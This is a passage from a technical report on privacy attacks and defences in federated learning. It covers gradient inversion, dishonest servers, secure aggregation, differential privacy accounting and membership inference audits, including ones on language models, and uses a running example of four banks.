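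*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that starts with the records that division returns intact. The server has its own copy of the model, so it can compute what each recovered record contributed to the gradient and subtract it. A neuron that two records had activated may then have only one unknown record left, which the server can recover by division and subtract in turn. Before each subtraction, the server checks that the candidate is a real record and not a mixture. It tries every possible label and accepts the candidate only if one of them reproduces the bias gradient it received, which also reveals the record's label.

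They tested the method on a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table shows the average share of each batch that an honest-but-curious server recovered from a single gradient.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small photos | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS, phone sensor readings in table form | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
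| MNIST, handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The recovered records are exact copies. Exactness matters more for a bank than for a photo service, because an approximate photo may still identify someone, while an approximate income or loan history could belong to many people. The method also finds unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few other records do, so a borrower with an odd financial history would be more exposed than a typical one.

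However, the attack works only if the network begins with a fully connected layer, its parameters are still random, and the client uses single-step training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging to future work, so their results do not refute the finding that several local steps make inversion much harder. Four banks that take hundreds of steps per round are much safer from this attack than banks that return a single gradient from a small batch early in training. A credit model could well begin with a fully connected layer, so the banks' choice of network may not protect them.

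### When the server breaks the protocol

A dishonest server can set up the model so that clients' updates reveal more about their data. Geiping and colleagues considered this almost trivial if the server can choose the network's design, because it can put a fully connected layer at the front. To detect this, clients would have to inspect every model they receive. Subtler attacks change only the model's parameters.

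One approach is to set the parameters so that each neuron responds to very few records. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, an earlier attack of this kind recovered about half of a batch of 100 with 1,000 neurons. Their own version, which mainly adjusts the biases, recovered 98% of the photos in ImageNet batches of 300. It recovered whole batches of 512 sensor records when the server had a batch of similar data to calibrate the biases.

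*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses several rounds and focuses on data in tables. The server gives several neurons the same weights but different biases, so each has a different threshold. One neuron might respond to borrowers with a weighted sum above 3, and the next to those above 4. The difference between their gradients comes from the borrowers between 3 and 4. If there is only one, the server can recover that person's record. Otherwise, it tries narrower gaps in the next round. An earlier attack based on this idea recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet photos in ten rounds.

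It was hard to tell whether a gap contained one record or several. People can see that a blurred mixture of photos is wrong, but a mixture of financial records may look like an ordinary customer's record. Diana and colleagues added an algebraic test that certifies when a gap contains exactly one record, and recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches. Their attack assumes that clients train in a single step on all their data and accept the server's parameters without checking them. *ARES* (2026) describes another attack that handles large batches without changing the network's design.

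Clients can check the parameters, though. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a detector that looks for statistical signs of tampering before local training begins. It can flag even subtle changes, and the paper concludes that, with such a detector, dishonest servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. That conclusion does not yet cover the attacks from 2026, which are newer than the detector. The protection also depends on who runs the check. A bank can inspect a model with its own software, but a phone user normally relies on an app from the company that runs the server.

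### Language models

A language model stores a list of numbers for each word, and training changes only the lists for words that occur in the data. These changes can therefore reveal which words a client used, though not their order. But in 2019, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed whole sentences from updates to BERT, a Google language model. After 30 steps of their search, they had recovered three sentences from a conference website almost completely, with a few errors in how the text was split into words.

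Du and colleagues doubted that such attacks would work on large language models. Most tests had used models that classify text, while clients mainly want to train models that write it. Training batches for the largest models can also contain millions of words or word fragments. Clients also often use methods such as LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additional matrices. They then send updates for only these matrices instead of the full gradient.

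Attackers have since turned to this kind of training. In *MineGrad* (2026), a dishonest server tampers with the original model before sending it out, and can also alter the small matrices in every round, to make a client's LoRA gradients reveal the client's data. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) proposes another attack on the gradients of large language models and also discusses LoRA. Sending fewer numbers makes the attacker's task harder, but it is not a reliable defence on its own.

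### Secure aggregation

All these attacks are easiest when the server can see each client's update separately. The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average, and secure aggregation lets it see only that sum. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known protocol in 2017. In it, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum.

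In the example above, the parameter for missed payments started at 0.2. Bank A raised it by 0.10, Bank B left it alone and Bank C raised it by 0.05. Multiplied by their numbers of records, their contributions are 100, 0 and 300. Banks A and B agree on the mask 730, A and C on 215, and B and C on 480. The banks then send:

| Bank | Contribution | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | + 730 + 215 | 1,045 |
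| B | 0 | − 730 + 480 | −250 |
| C | 300 | − 215 − 480 | −395 |
| Sum | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The server divides 400 by the 10,000 records and gets an average increase of 0.04, which gives the same new value of 0.24 as before. It cannot work out any single bank's contribution from the numbers it received. Real protocols use whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates. These numbers start again from zero after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, which makes each masked number look completely random.

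The protocol must also deal with clients that lose their connection. If Bank C drops out before it sends its number, the server gets 1,045 − 250 = 795, when the correct sum for A and B is 100. The difference, 695, consists of the two masks that A and B shared with C. To prepare for this, each client gives the others encrypted pieces of the secrets behind its masks, so that enough of the remaining clients can together reconstruct those secrets. A dishonest server that already had Bank C's number could abuse this by pretending that C had dropped out. Each client therefore also adds a private mask that it chooses alone. The remaining clients help to remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

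*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) says that cryptographic methods such as secure aggregation can presumably stop eavesdropping completely. That is reasonable if the eavesdropper sees only the masked numbers, but a dishonest server has more ways to attack.

One way a server can defeat secure aggregation is to send different models to different clients, an attack Dario Pasquini and colleagues described in 2022. In a neural network, the server can give Banks B and C parameters that keep the neurons at zero for every record. Those banks' gradients are then also zero, so the sum is Bank A's update alone, even though all the masks cancelled correctly. The banks can prevent this by comparing digital fingerprints of their models before they train.

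The server's operator can also control some of the clients. If Banks B and C share their updates with the operator, it can subtract them from the sum to get Bank A's update. On a phone network, the operator might create many fake clients and put one real user among them. Secure aggregation therefore protects a client only if enough of the others are real and independent of the operator.

Even the sum of honest clients' updates can reveal training records. In single-step training, the sum of the banks' gradients is the gradient for all their batches together. If four banks use batches of 32, the server effectively receives the gradient for a batch of 128, a size at which Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered almost all ImageNet photos from a new model. The server would still have the records, though it would not know which bank each came from. With thousands of phones, the combined batch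 would be far larger, and the passive form of the attack would recover very little.

Secure aggregation also does not stop membership inference. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that developers typically combine it with differential privacy for this reason.

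## How differential privacy works and what it guarantees

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006 for statistics computed from databases, and other researchers later applied it to machine learning.

### The definition

A training program M satisfies differential privacy with the parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for any set S of possible outputs,

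P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D might contain all of Bank A's borrowers, and D′ the same borrowers except Ms Li. M takes a dataset and returns a model. M uses random numbers, so it can return different models from the same data. S can be any set of models, such as all those that give Ms Li a risk above 0.9, and P[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the model M returns from D is in S. The number e is about 2.718.

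Suppose δ is zero and the program has a 10% chance of returning a model in S when it trains without Ms Li's record. Adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 11% if ε is 0.1, or about 27% if ε is 1. The formula also holds with D and D′ swapped, so if ε is 1, adding her record cannot lower the chance below about 3.7%.

Differential privacy requires randomness. If a program always returned the same model from the same data, an attacker who knew every other record could run it with and without Ms Li's record and see which result matched the published model.

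Delta allows for a small chance that the limit set by epsilon fails. It has to be very small because, in a dataset of 10,000 borrowers, a program that published one complete record, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1 in 10,000. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends a delta smaller than one divided by the number of records.

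The guarantee does not depend on what the attacker already knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model's parameters, knows exactly how the training works and controls every record except the target's. No one can weaken the guarantee by analysing the finished model, however much computing power they use, unless they go back to the original data.

### One step of private training

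Differentially private gradient descent, the method Abadi and colleagues developed, limits each record's influence at every step of training. They rejected the simplest approach, which is to train a model normally and add noise to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful limit on how much one record can change a trained neural network. Adding enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

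At the start of each training step, the program picks a random sample of records. Each record has the same small probability q of being picked, so Ms Li's record is not used in most steps. The program then computes a separate gradient for each record in the sample. This takes more computation than ordinary training, which needs only the average gradient.

Next, the program clips each gradient g to a maximum length C:

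g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A gradient shorter than C stays the same, and a longer one shrinks to length C.

With the bias included, the two borrowers in the batch example have gradients of (−2, −1, −1) and (0, 3.2, 0.8), with lengths of about 2.45 and 3.30. If C is 1, clipping turns them into (−0.82, −0.41, −0.41) and (0, 0.97, 0.24). Clipping keeps the direction of each gradient, so it does not hide anyone by itself. Dividing the first two numbers of the first clipped gradient by the third still gives 2 and 1, the borrower's record. But clipping ensures that no record can move the sum by more than C, so the program can calculate how much noise to add.

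The program sums the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to each number in the sum. It draws the noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σC. The sum for the two borrowers is (−0.82, 0.56, −0.17). If σ is 1 and the random draws are 0.90, −1.30 and 0.40, the result is (0.08, −0.74, 0.23). An attacker can learn very little about either borrower from this, but it is also useless for training because the noise has reversed the sign of every number.

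Larger samples solve this problem. In one experiment, Abadi and colleagues used samples of about 600 records and a σ of 4, so the noise in each number was four times as large as the most that any one record could contribute. After the program divided by 600, the noise had a standard deviation of less than 0.7% of C, so a pattern shared by many records could still show in the average. Finally, the program moves the parameters a small distance against the noisy average gradient, as in ordinary training, and starts the next step with a new sample.

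A low clipping threshold C distorts the average gradient because it shrinks large gradients more than small ones, while a high C requires more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Privacy loss builds up from step to step, and adding the epsilons of all steps usually gives a total too high to be useful. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the tightest possible bound on the total privacy loss when only the epsilon and delta of each step are known.

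Abadi and colleagues obtained a lower total by taking into account that the noise is Gaussian and that each step uses a random sample. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the record and its probability without it. This loss depends on the random noise and is rarely large. Their "moments accountant" computes statistics on how often large losses can occur, adds these up over the steps, and converts the total into an epsilon for a chosen delta.

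With a q of 1%, a σ of 4 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the best general formula in the comparison gave an epsilon of 9.34 after 10,000 steps, while the moments accountant gave 1.26. After 40,000 steps, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. The training is identical in both cases, but the moments accountant proves a tighter bound, so two epsilons are comparable only if they were calculated in similar ways.

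Every use of the data adds to the privacy loss. If a bank trains ten models with different settings and keeps the best one, the nine discarded runs count too.

Abadi and colleagues also measured how much the noise reduced accuracy. On the MNIST digits, their network recognised 98.3% of the test images without differential privacy. With it, the network recognised 97% at an epsilon of 8, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5. The loss was greater on the CIFAR-10 photos, where accuracy fell from about 80% to 73% at an epsilon of 8 and 67% at 2. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they trained part of the network without noise, on other images that they treated as public.

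### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines Bank A's model and answers either "Ms Li was in the training data" or "she was not". Let S be the set of all models for which the attacker would say that she was. If her record was in the data, the probability of a correct accusation is P[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of a false accusation is P[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

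true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Kairouz and colleagues proved that a program satisfies differential privacy exactly when every possible attack obeys this inequality and a matching one for the attacker's "no" answers:

1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ

The next table shows the highest possible true-positive rate for an attacker who wrongly identifies only 1% of the people outside the training data as being in it. It ignores delta, which is tiny in practice.

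| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

For an epsilon of 8, the first inequality allows a rate of 2,981%, which is no limit, and the second lowers it only to 99.97%. Suppose the banks had trained only on customers in debt restructuring, and an attacker tested 1,000 of those customers and 1,000 other people, making about 10 false accusations. With an epsilon of 1, the attacker could expect to identify at most about 27 of the customers. With an epsilon of 8, the formula would allow the attacker to identify practically all of them.

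The real limit for an epsilon of about 8 is often much better than this, because a single pair of epsilon and delta leaves out much of what the privacy accounting establishes. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a large image classifier. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the classifier's epsilon and delta allow a true-positive rate of up to 99.95%, but a full analysis of the same training run lowers the limit to 61%.

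Gomez and colleagues propose to report a different number, μ (mu). It compares the attacker's task to a simple guessing game. The attacker sees one number from one of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres μ apart, and has to say which curve it came from. If μ is zero, the curves coincide and the attacker can only guess. The limit is

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

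where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. A limit of 61% at a false-positive rate of 10% corresponds to a μ of about 1.56. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is then about 22%. This is a real restriction, though it would hardly reassure somebody whose debts are at stake.

The same work shows that a lower epsilon does not always mean better protection. A program with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of one in a billion can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 and a delta of 1 in 100,000.

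### Records, sequences and people

A guarantee covers only the unit in which D and D′ differ, which is a single training example in the method of Abadi and colleagues. If Ms Li has taken out five loans and Bank A stores each as a separate record, an epsilon of 1 per record limits what the model reveals about each loan. For all five together, the epsilon can be as high as 5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raises the upper limit on the chance of detecting that she is a customer at all from 2.7%, for an epsilon of 1, to 99.3%.

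User-level protection treats everything one person contributed as a single unit. According to *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a guide for practitioners, this is a stronger guarantee but can be harder to achieve. The program has to clip each person's total contribution, so it needs to know which records belong to the same person.

In federated learning, the protected unit can also be all the data held by one client. *Belt and Braces*, a review article on combining the two techniques, recommends this unit. A client such as a phone usually holds one person's data, but a bank holds data on thousands of customers. If a customer borrows from two banks, their data is split between two clients, so a guarantee for each bank does not protect that customer's data as one unit.

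For language models, the unit is often a piece of text. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Its epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's technical report, explains that a long document can fill several sequences and that the training data could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units, so it is much weaker for a person whose name and address appear on hundreds of web pages than for a passage that occurs once.

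### Why attacks usually achieve less than the limit allows

Researchers also estimate a lower bound on epsilon by attacking a model. If an attack reaches a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%, the ratio is 3, and the training's real epsilon must be at least the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This lower bound is often far below the upper bound that a proof provides.

*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) investigated this gap by giving attackers increasing power over models trained on MNIST with an epsilon of 2. The measured epsilon was much lower when attackers could only make realistic use of the finished model, but it reached 2 when they had every power the proof allows, including choosing the dataset and inserting false gradients. A better proof therefore cannot lower the limit for this training method unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

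Part of the gap comes from the definition, which has to hold for every possible dataset, including one designed to make a single record stand out. An ordinary borrower among thousands of similar ones is harder to detect. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step and can control gradients, whereas most outsiders see only the final model. Nasr and colleagues point out that participants in federated learning can control gradients. The banks should therefore not rely on the whole gap to protect them from one another. Hiding the intermediate models may not help much, since Nasr and colleagues found that access to the final model alone was almost as useful to an attacker.

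*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on fine-tuned language models, which somebody has trained further on their own data. The attack needs no extra training and only two computations per query. Its results suggest that weaker tests may greatly understate how much such models leak.

Better test records also help. Auditors often plant "canaries", made-up records whose traces they then look for in the finished model. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to design canaries for image classifiers. The measured epsilon was several times higher with these than with earlier canaries. The improvement was less consistent when models were trained with an epsilon of 1, probably because the stronger noise hid the traces.

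### Extracting secrets from language models

An early experiment suggested that even very weak differential privacy could stop a language model from memorising secrets. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a made-up secret, called a canary, to the training text of a small model that predicts the next character. They then measured the canary's exposure, which is high if the model assigns the canary a higher probability than other possible secrets of the same form. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. The table shows some of their results, including test loss, which measures errors on new text (lower is better).

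| Training | Test loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| ε = 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| ε = 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| ε = 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Carlini and colleagues could extract the canary from the model trained without differential privacy, but not from any trained with it, even at an epsilon of a billion, which guarantees nothing. Common methods against overfitting, such as randomly switching off neurons during training, did not prevent extraction. But differential privacy raised the test loss by about 8% in the weakest setting shown and 44% in the strongest, and training took 10 to 100 times as long.

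Tests with stronger canaries have since shown that such weak settings are less safe than they looked. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron. They set the noise to 1/256 of the clipping bound. The proved limit on μ was in the thousands, too high to be a useful guarantee.

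This small amount of noise still reduced memorisation considerably. Mitchell and colleagues regarded a measured μ above 1.35 as worrying, which corresponds to a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%. After about 1,350 steps, all the older kinds of canary were below that threshold, but some new ones, which they had produced by asking a language model for realistic but unusual emails, were still above it. When they trained for twice as long, to match the quality of a model without differential privacy, again only the new canaries showed worrying memorisation, so a company that relied on the older kinds would have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

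VaultGemma is a much larger test, and it has a meaningful privacy guarantee. Google's team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text. This test detects only copied text, so it could miss the fainter traces that membership inference uses.

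VaultGemma is less capable than an ordinary model of its size. It scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, against 61% for Gemma 3 with a billion parameters. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the scores were 11% and 40%. The gap is due partly to noise and partly to Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. Google's team described VaultGemma's overall performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

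### Membership inference against fine-tuned language models

Most organisations fine-tune an existing model and apply differential privacy only at that stage. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this protects the fine-tuning data. The main model was Pythia, an open language model with a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it in four ways, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and training only the last layer, and tried to keep the resulting models similar in quality so that the comparison was fair.

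Attack success is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The weaker attack in the table compares the fine-tuned model with the original Pythia. The stronger one compares it with a second model that the attacker has fine-tuned in the same way on similar data.

| Attack | Fine-tuning data | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
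|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Unlike Pythia's original training data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Weaker | Like the original data or part of it | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Stronger | Unlike the original data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Stronger | Like the original data or part of it | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Models trained with an epsilon of 8 still leak a good deal of information under the stronger attack, though almost none under the weaker one. Results also vary widely around the averages. On a set of chat conversations, the stronger attack scored 0.98 against a model with a privately trained last layer and an epsilon of 8, but 0.69 against one trained with LoRA and the same epsilon. A bank therefore cannot tell from an epsilon of 8 how vulnerable its model is in practice.

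The stronger attack's average scores of 0.61 and 0.64 for an epsilon of 0.1 should be treated with caution, because they are well above what that guarantee allows. The highest possible score is e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.525, apart from chance variation and the tiny effect of delta. Either something other than membership raised the scores, such as choosing the attack's settings after seeing which worked best, or the training did not achieve the stated epsilon. The scores for an epsilon of 8 do not have this problem, because that guarantee allows almost any score.

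Marek and colleagues also found that fine-tuning data tended to leak more when it resembled the model's original training data, even if the two shared no records. When the fine-tuning data was unlike the original data, LoRA and another method that trains few parameters generally protected it better than full fine-tuning did at an epsilon of 8.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) also reports a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on the Enron emails with epsilons of 4 and 8. Their audits mostly measured an epsilon above 1 after full fine-tuning, but not always after LoRA. A low measurement may mean that LoRA memorises less, or only that the audit's canaries were poorly suited to it. Mitchell and colleagues found that models with little capacity for fine-tuning memorise fairly ordinary canaries better than very random ones.

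### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide facts about the whole population, since training is meant to find them. If Bank A's model learns that people with four open loans often default, anyone who knows that Ms Li has four loans can infer that she is a risky borrower. The inference would be just as easy if she had never been a customer of the bank. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a presentation by Near, Darais and colleagues on NIST's advice for practitioners, includes useful information about the population in its definition of a privacy-preserving analysis. Differential privacy therefore does not stop property inference, which targets facts of this kind.

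A secret that occurs in many records can also leak. Suppose 300 loan files contain the same internal password. The guarantee limits each file's influence, but the model may learn the password from all of them together, as it learns any other common pattern. In tests without differential privacy, Mitchell and colleagues found that models with more capacity needed fewer repetitions to memorise a canary. Removing duplicates before training helps but can miss copies that differ slightly.

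The guarantee does not protect against model extraction because it concerns the training data and already assumes that the attacker may have the model. For example, Google published all of VaultGemma's parameters, and the guarantee for its training data still holds.

Data from an earlier stage of training also remains exposed if only the later stage uses differential privacy. When a bank fine-tunes a language model with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the bank's records but not the web pages and books that another company first used to train the model. Google's team says it trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the beginning partly because private fine-tuning cannot erase what a model has already memorised.

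Finally, the training program needs the original records to compute gradients. In the usual form of differential privacy, whoever runs the program can see those records, and so can an intruder who copies Bank A's database before training.

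## Combining the two techniques

The 2021 white paper recommends combining federated learning with differential privacy, which requires someone to add noise during training. Who adds it affects both the model's accuracy and whom the clients must trust.

### Three places to add the noise

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 phones and wants to hide each phone's entire update. Clipping first limits the length of each update to at most C, regardless of who adds the noise. One unit of noise here means Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of C in every parameter.

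With central noise, the phones send their exact updates, and the server adds them up and adds one unit of noise to the sum. This protects the phones' owners from one another and from anyone who uses the finished model, but not from the server. An intruder there sees every update before the noise is added and can try gradient inversion on it. Secure aggregation would let the intruder see only the exact sum, but the owners would still have to trust the operator to add the noise.

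With local noise, each phone adds a full unit of noise to its update before sending it. The intruder sees only noisy updates, so the clients need to trust only the software on their own phones.

With distributed noise, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation shows the server only the sum, which contains a full unit of noise. The intruder sees masked numbers and a noisy total. The clients must trust the aggregation protocol and trust that enough other clients add their shares. *Belt and Braces* describes a variant in which a trusted intermediary shuffles lightly noised updates so that the server cannot tell who sent which.

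The loss of accuracy depends on how random errors add up. Adding one unit of noise to the sum of n updates leaves 1/n of a unit in the average. If every client adds a unit, the errors partly cancel, so the sum contains √n units and the average contains 1/√n of a unit. In the distributed method, each client adds only 1/√n of a unit, so the sum again contains one unit and the average contains 1/n of a unit.

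| Clients | Noise in the average, central or distributed | Noise in the average, local | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

With local noise, the company would need 100 million phones to get an average as precise as central noise gives it with 10,000.

Large models make this worse, because clipping limits the length of the whole update while the noise goes into every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, one unit of noise has a length of about 1,000 C. Averaged over 10,000 phones, central noise has a length of about 0.1 C and local noise about 10 C, although the average update cannot be longer than C. Clients can reduce the problem by sending only the most important parameters, but they lose the information in the others.

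By contrast, the four banks mainly want to protect individual borrowers, and for them local noise is only twice as large as central noise. Each bank can clip the gradients of thousands of its own borrowers and add noise to their sum, as in ordinary private training, so the banks don't have to trust the server.

Distributed noise looks best in the calculations, but its protection depends on the other participants. If the server's operator controls half of the 10,000 phones, it knows their noise and can subtract it, which leaves about 0.71 units. To keep a full unit, every phone has to add about 1.4 times its normal share. If three of four banks colluded against the fourth, only the fourth bank's own half unit of noise would protect it.

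Secure aggregation also works with whole numbers, so the noise must be whole numbers too. Adding noise drawn from rounded bell curves produces a different kind of distribution, which complicates the privacy accounting. Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts, avoids this problem because its sum is also Skellam noise. *Belt and Braces* nevertheless describes a practical protocol for production systems as an open problem. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, add that distributed methods match the accuracy of central noise for simple sums but not for some harder problems.

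In the Chinese review *Survey of federated learning based on differential privacy*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compare differential privacy with two cryptographic methods. They rate its communication overhead as low, that of homomorphic encryption as high and that of secure multi-party computation as very high. They give lower accuracy as the main drawback of differential privacy. Like the 2021 white paper, they recommend differential privacy against attacks on privacy and list other remedies for poisoning and adversarial examples.

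### Training on phones that come and go

Differentially private federated averaging (DP-FedAvg) is the standard method when the server adds the noise. It works like the private training method of Abadi and colleagues, except that the server randomly samples clients instead of records in each round, and clips each client's whole update instead of each record's gradient.

Choosing phones at random lowers the calculated epsilon, since an attacker cannot be sure that a particular phone took part in a given round. This calculation requires every phone to have a known chance of being picked. In practice, phones go offline or drop out halfway through a round, and the server doesn't know in advance how many will be available. If one group of phones is available only at night, those phones are much more likely than others to take part in night-time rounds, and the calculated epsilon may be too low.

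*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL, a successor whose privacy guarantee does not depend on random selection. Its name comes from an older training method, "follow the regularised leader". DP-FTRL relies on the fact that the model after any round depends on the running total of all updates so far. If the server adds an independent unit of noise in every round, the total after 1,024 rounds contains √1,024, or 32, units of noise.

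DP-FTRL adds noise to blocks of rounds instead. Each single round is a block, as is each pair, each group of four and so on, up to all 1,024. The server can build any running total from at most ten blocks. The total after seven rounds, for example, consists of a block of four, a block of two and a single round. Each update belongs to 11 blocks, so each block needs √11, or about 3.3, units of noise to give the same protection. A running total of ten blocks then contains √10 × 3.3, or about 10.5, units of noise, about a third of the 32 units that independent noise would leave. Successive totals share many blocks, so their noise is correlated.

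This calculation assumes that each phone takes part only once. A phone that returns contributes to more blocks, so protecting it requires more noise. But phones can enforce a limit themselves, without any random draw by the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which each phone logs its contributions and can limit them to one a day or one per task.

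DP-FTRL is hard to combine with distributed noise because it requires a record of the noise from earlier rounds, while the participating phones keep changing. Eichner and colleagues say that such difficulties leave a gap in accuracy between central and distributed training. A company that wants the more accurate central method therefore has to ask its users to trust the server.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

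In *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022) set out to prove that private federated learning must give up some accuracy. Three of the five authors, including Yang Qiang, worked at WeBank.

They assume horizontal federated learning and an honest-but-curious attacker who sees what the clients send. Privacy leakage is the distance between the attacker's beliefs about a client's data before and after seeing the protected update, averaged over the clients. It is zero if the update tells the attacker nothing. Utility loss is the accuracy that the combined model loses because of the protection. The theorem states that

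privacy leakage + C₂ × utility loss ≥ C₁

C₁ is the leakage without protection, and C₂ depends on the data, the measure of accuracy and the protection method. For example, if C₁ were 0.6 and C₂ were 10, reducing the leakage to 0.2 would lower accuracy by at least four percentage points, because 0.2 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.6.

The proof measures distances between the attacker's beliefs. The distance from the initial belief to the belief after an unprotected update is at most the distance from the initial belief to the belief after a protected update, plus the distance between the two later beliefs. The first distance in this sum is the remaining leakage. The second can be large only if the protection changes the updates a great deal.

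To connect these changes to accuracy, Zhang and colleagues assume that a model altered by the protection seldom ends up among the nearly optimal ones. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), a follow-up, explains that this assumption excludes cases in which accuracy is constant and most of the possible models are nearly optimal. It is uncertain whether large neural networks satisfy this assumption, because many different sets of parameters can work about equally well.

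The theorem is also weaker than its name suggests. It requires only a tiny loss of accuracy when C₂ is large, which happens when the protection changes individual updates much more than their combination. Secure aggregation is the extreme case because its masks disguise each update but cancel in the sum. Zhang and colleagues find no loss of accuracy for secret sharing, the category in which they place secure aggregation. Their only objection is that it requires heavy communication, so the follow-up adds efficiency to the trade-off as a third factor.

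For homomorphic encryption, they find no leakage but a utility loss of at least C₁/C₂. The loss arises because they measure accuracy for a server that cannot decrypt the model, and clients who hold the key would not suffer it.

A bank could not use the theorem to choose a safe amount of noise. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on leakage for Gaussian noise, but a bank needs an upper bound to make a promise to its borrowers, and differential privacy provides one. Average leakage across clients can also be low while one client's data is badly exposed. The theorem does not cover servers that break the protocol, and it excludes secure hardware because clients would have to send private data to a trusted third party.

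### Checking what the server does

Clients cannot tell from the model they receive whether the server added the noise required for differential privacy. A dishonest operator could leave it out, or add it and keep a copy of the clients' original updates. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* called strong protection against a hostile server a significant open problem.

A server's operator can get around differential privacy even if the server adds noise every time. Eichner and colleagues point out that the operator could repeat a computation with fresh noise and average the results, and 100 repetitions would reduce the noise to a tenth. If the system always reused the same noise, the operator could run the computation with and without one person's data and subtract one result from the other to isolate that person's contribution. The operator could also enter many copies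 of one person's data, which would give that person more influence on the result than the noise can hide.

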